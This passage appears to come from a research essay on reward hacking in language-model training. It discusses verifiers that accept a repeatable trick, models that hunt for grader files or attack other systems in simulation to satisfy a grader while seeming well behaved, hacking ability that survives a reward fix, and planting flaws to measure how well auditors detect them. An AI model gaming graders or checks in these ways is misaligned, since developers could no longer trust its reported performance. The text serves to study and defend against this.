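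A flaw that rewards one repeatable trick can be far more damaging. In the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, accuracy fell below 1% when the verifier accepted any answer containing "python". The harm therefore depends less on the average number of errors than on whether the same behaviour earns reward on many tasks.

Both experiments measured skill, but a model can learn dishonest habits without becoming less skilled. It may still write programs that work on new tasks even if it has learned to look for the grader's files whenever a task is hard. The Claude model that Qi and colleagues trained on 80 hackable environments attacked other systems in simulations to satisfy a grader, yet appeared well behaved elsewhere. Zhang's test of coding ability would not have detected this behavior.

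Zhang, however, argues that the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment read as honest attempts, so training on them may not teach a model that it is cheating. If a model's sense that it is cheating is what spreads to other situations, as the studies of wider misbehaviour suggest, accidental errors should be much less dangerous than deliberate hacks. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

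Repairing the reward later may not undo what a model has learned. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which training with a correct reward lowered the rate of hacking to 3%, but the underlying ability to hack remained. Partial checks during training can also fail. In one programming experiment in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), re-checking a limited number of answers with a stricter verifier suppressed hacking at an audit budget of 0.2 but not at 0.1, in both runs at each budget. Using the same audits differently did suppress hacking at 0.1, so the result depends on how a developer uses the audits as well as how many answers are checked.

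### Measuring detection with planted flaws

A developer cannot estimate d from its list of fixes, because the list leaves out the flaws that nobody caught. It needs a set of known flaws. It could plant flaws in copies of real environments, mix these copies with untouched ones, and send them all through the normal audit without telling the auditors.

A small test could distinguish the two illustrative rates. With 100 planted flaws and 10 rounds, auditors with d = 0.05 would find about 40 flaws, and auditors with d = 0.005 would find about 5. If they found none in these 1,000 chances, d would probably be below 0.003. The developer should also record which flaws each round finds, because further rounds would add nothing if they kept finding the same 40.

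The measured d depends heavily on which flaws developers plant. They could plant realistic ones by reversing old repairs, such as the 305 fixes from Avalon-M1. But someone has already found all of those flaws, so they are probably easier to spot than the ones still hidden, and the measured d would be too high. Newly invented flaws would cause the same bias if auditors already know that type of flaw.

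Planted flaws can also show when a policy starts to use a shortcut. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a proposal by Roth and colleagues to build hacking opportunities into environments so that a program can determine with certainty whether a model took one. If a developer logged the first use and the first audit report for each planted flaw, the time between them would measure how long exploitation goes unnoticed. This should be done in a separate training run, since the production model would learn to hack if it received real reward for exploiting a planted flaw.

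Developers cannot plant some opportunities because they are already part of the task. As the same paper points out, a model that has to support its claims can always invent a reference. For these cases, a developer could test whether the auditors catch answers that experts have confirmed as wrong.

A similar method can test the verifier itself. Rajan gave scientific graders corrupted outputs, and one grader gave full reward to tables whose main results had been replaced with "not a number", because it checked only the number of rows and the smallest value. This kind of test measures how much wrong work a verifier accepts, while planted flaws measure how much of that wrong work an audit would notice.
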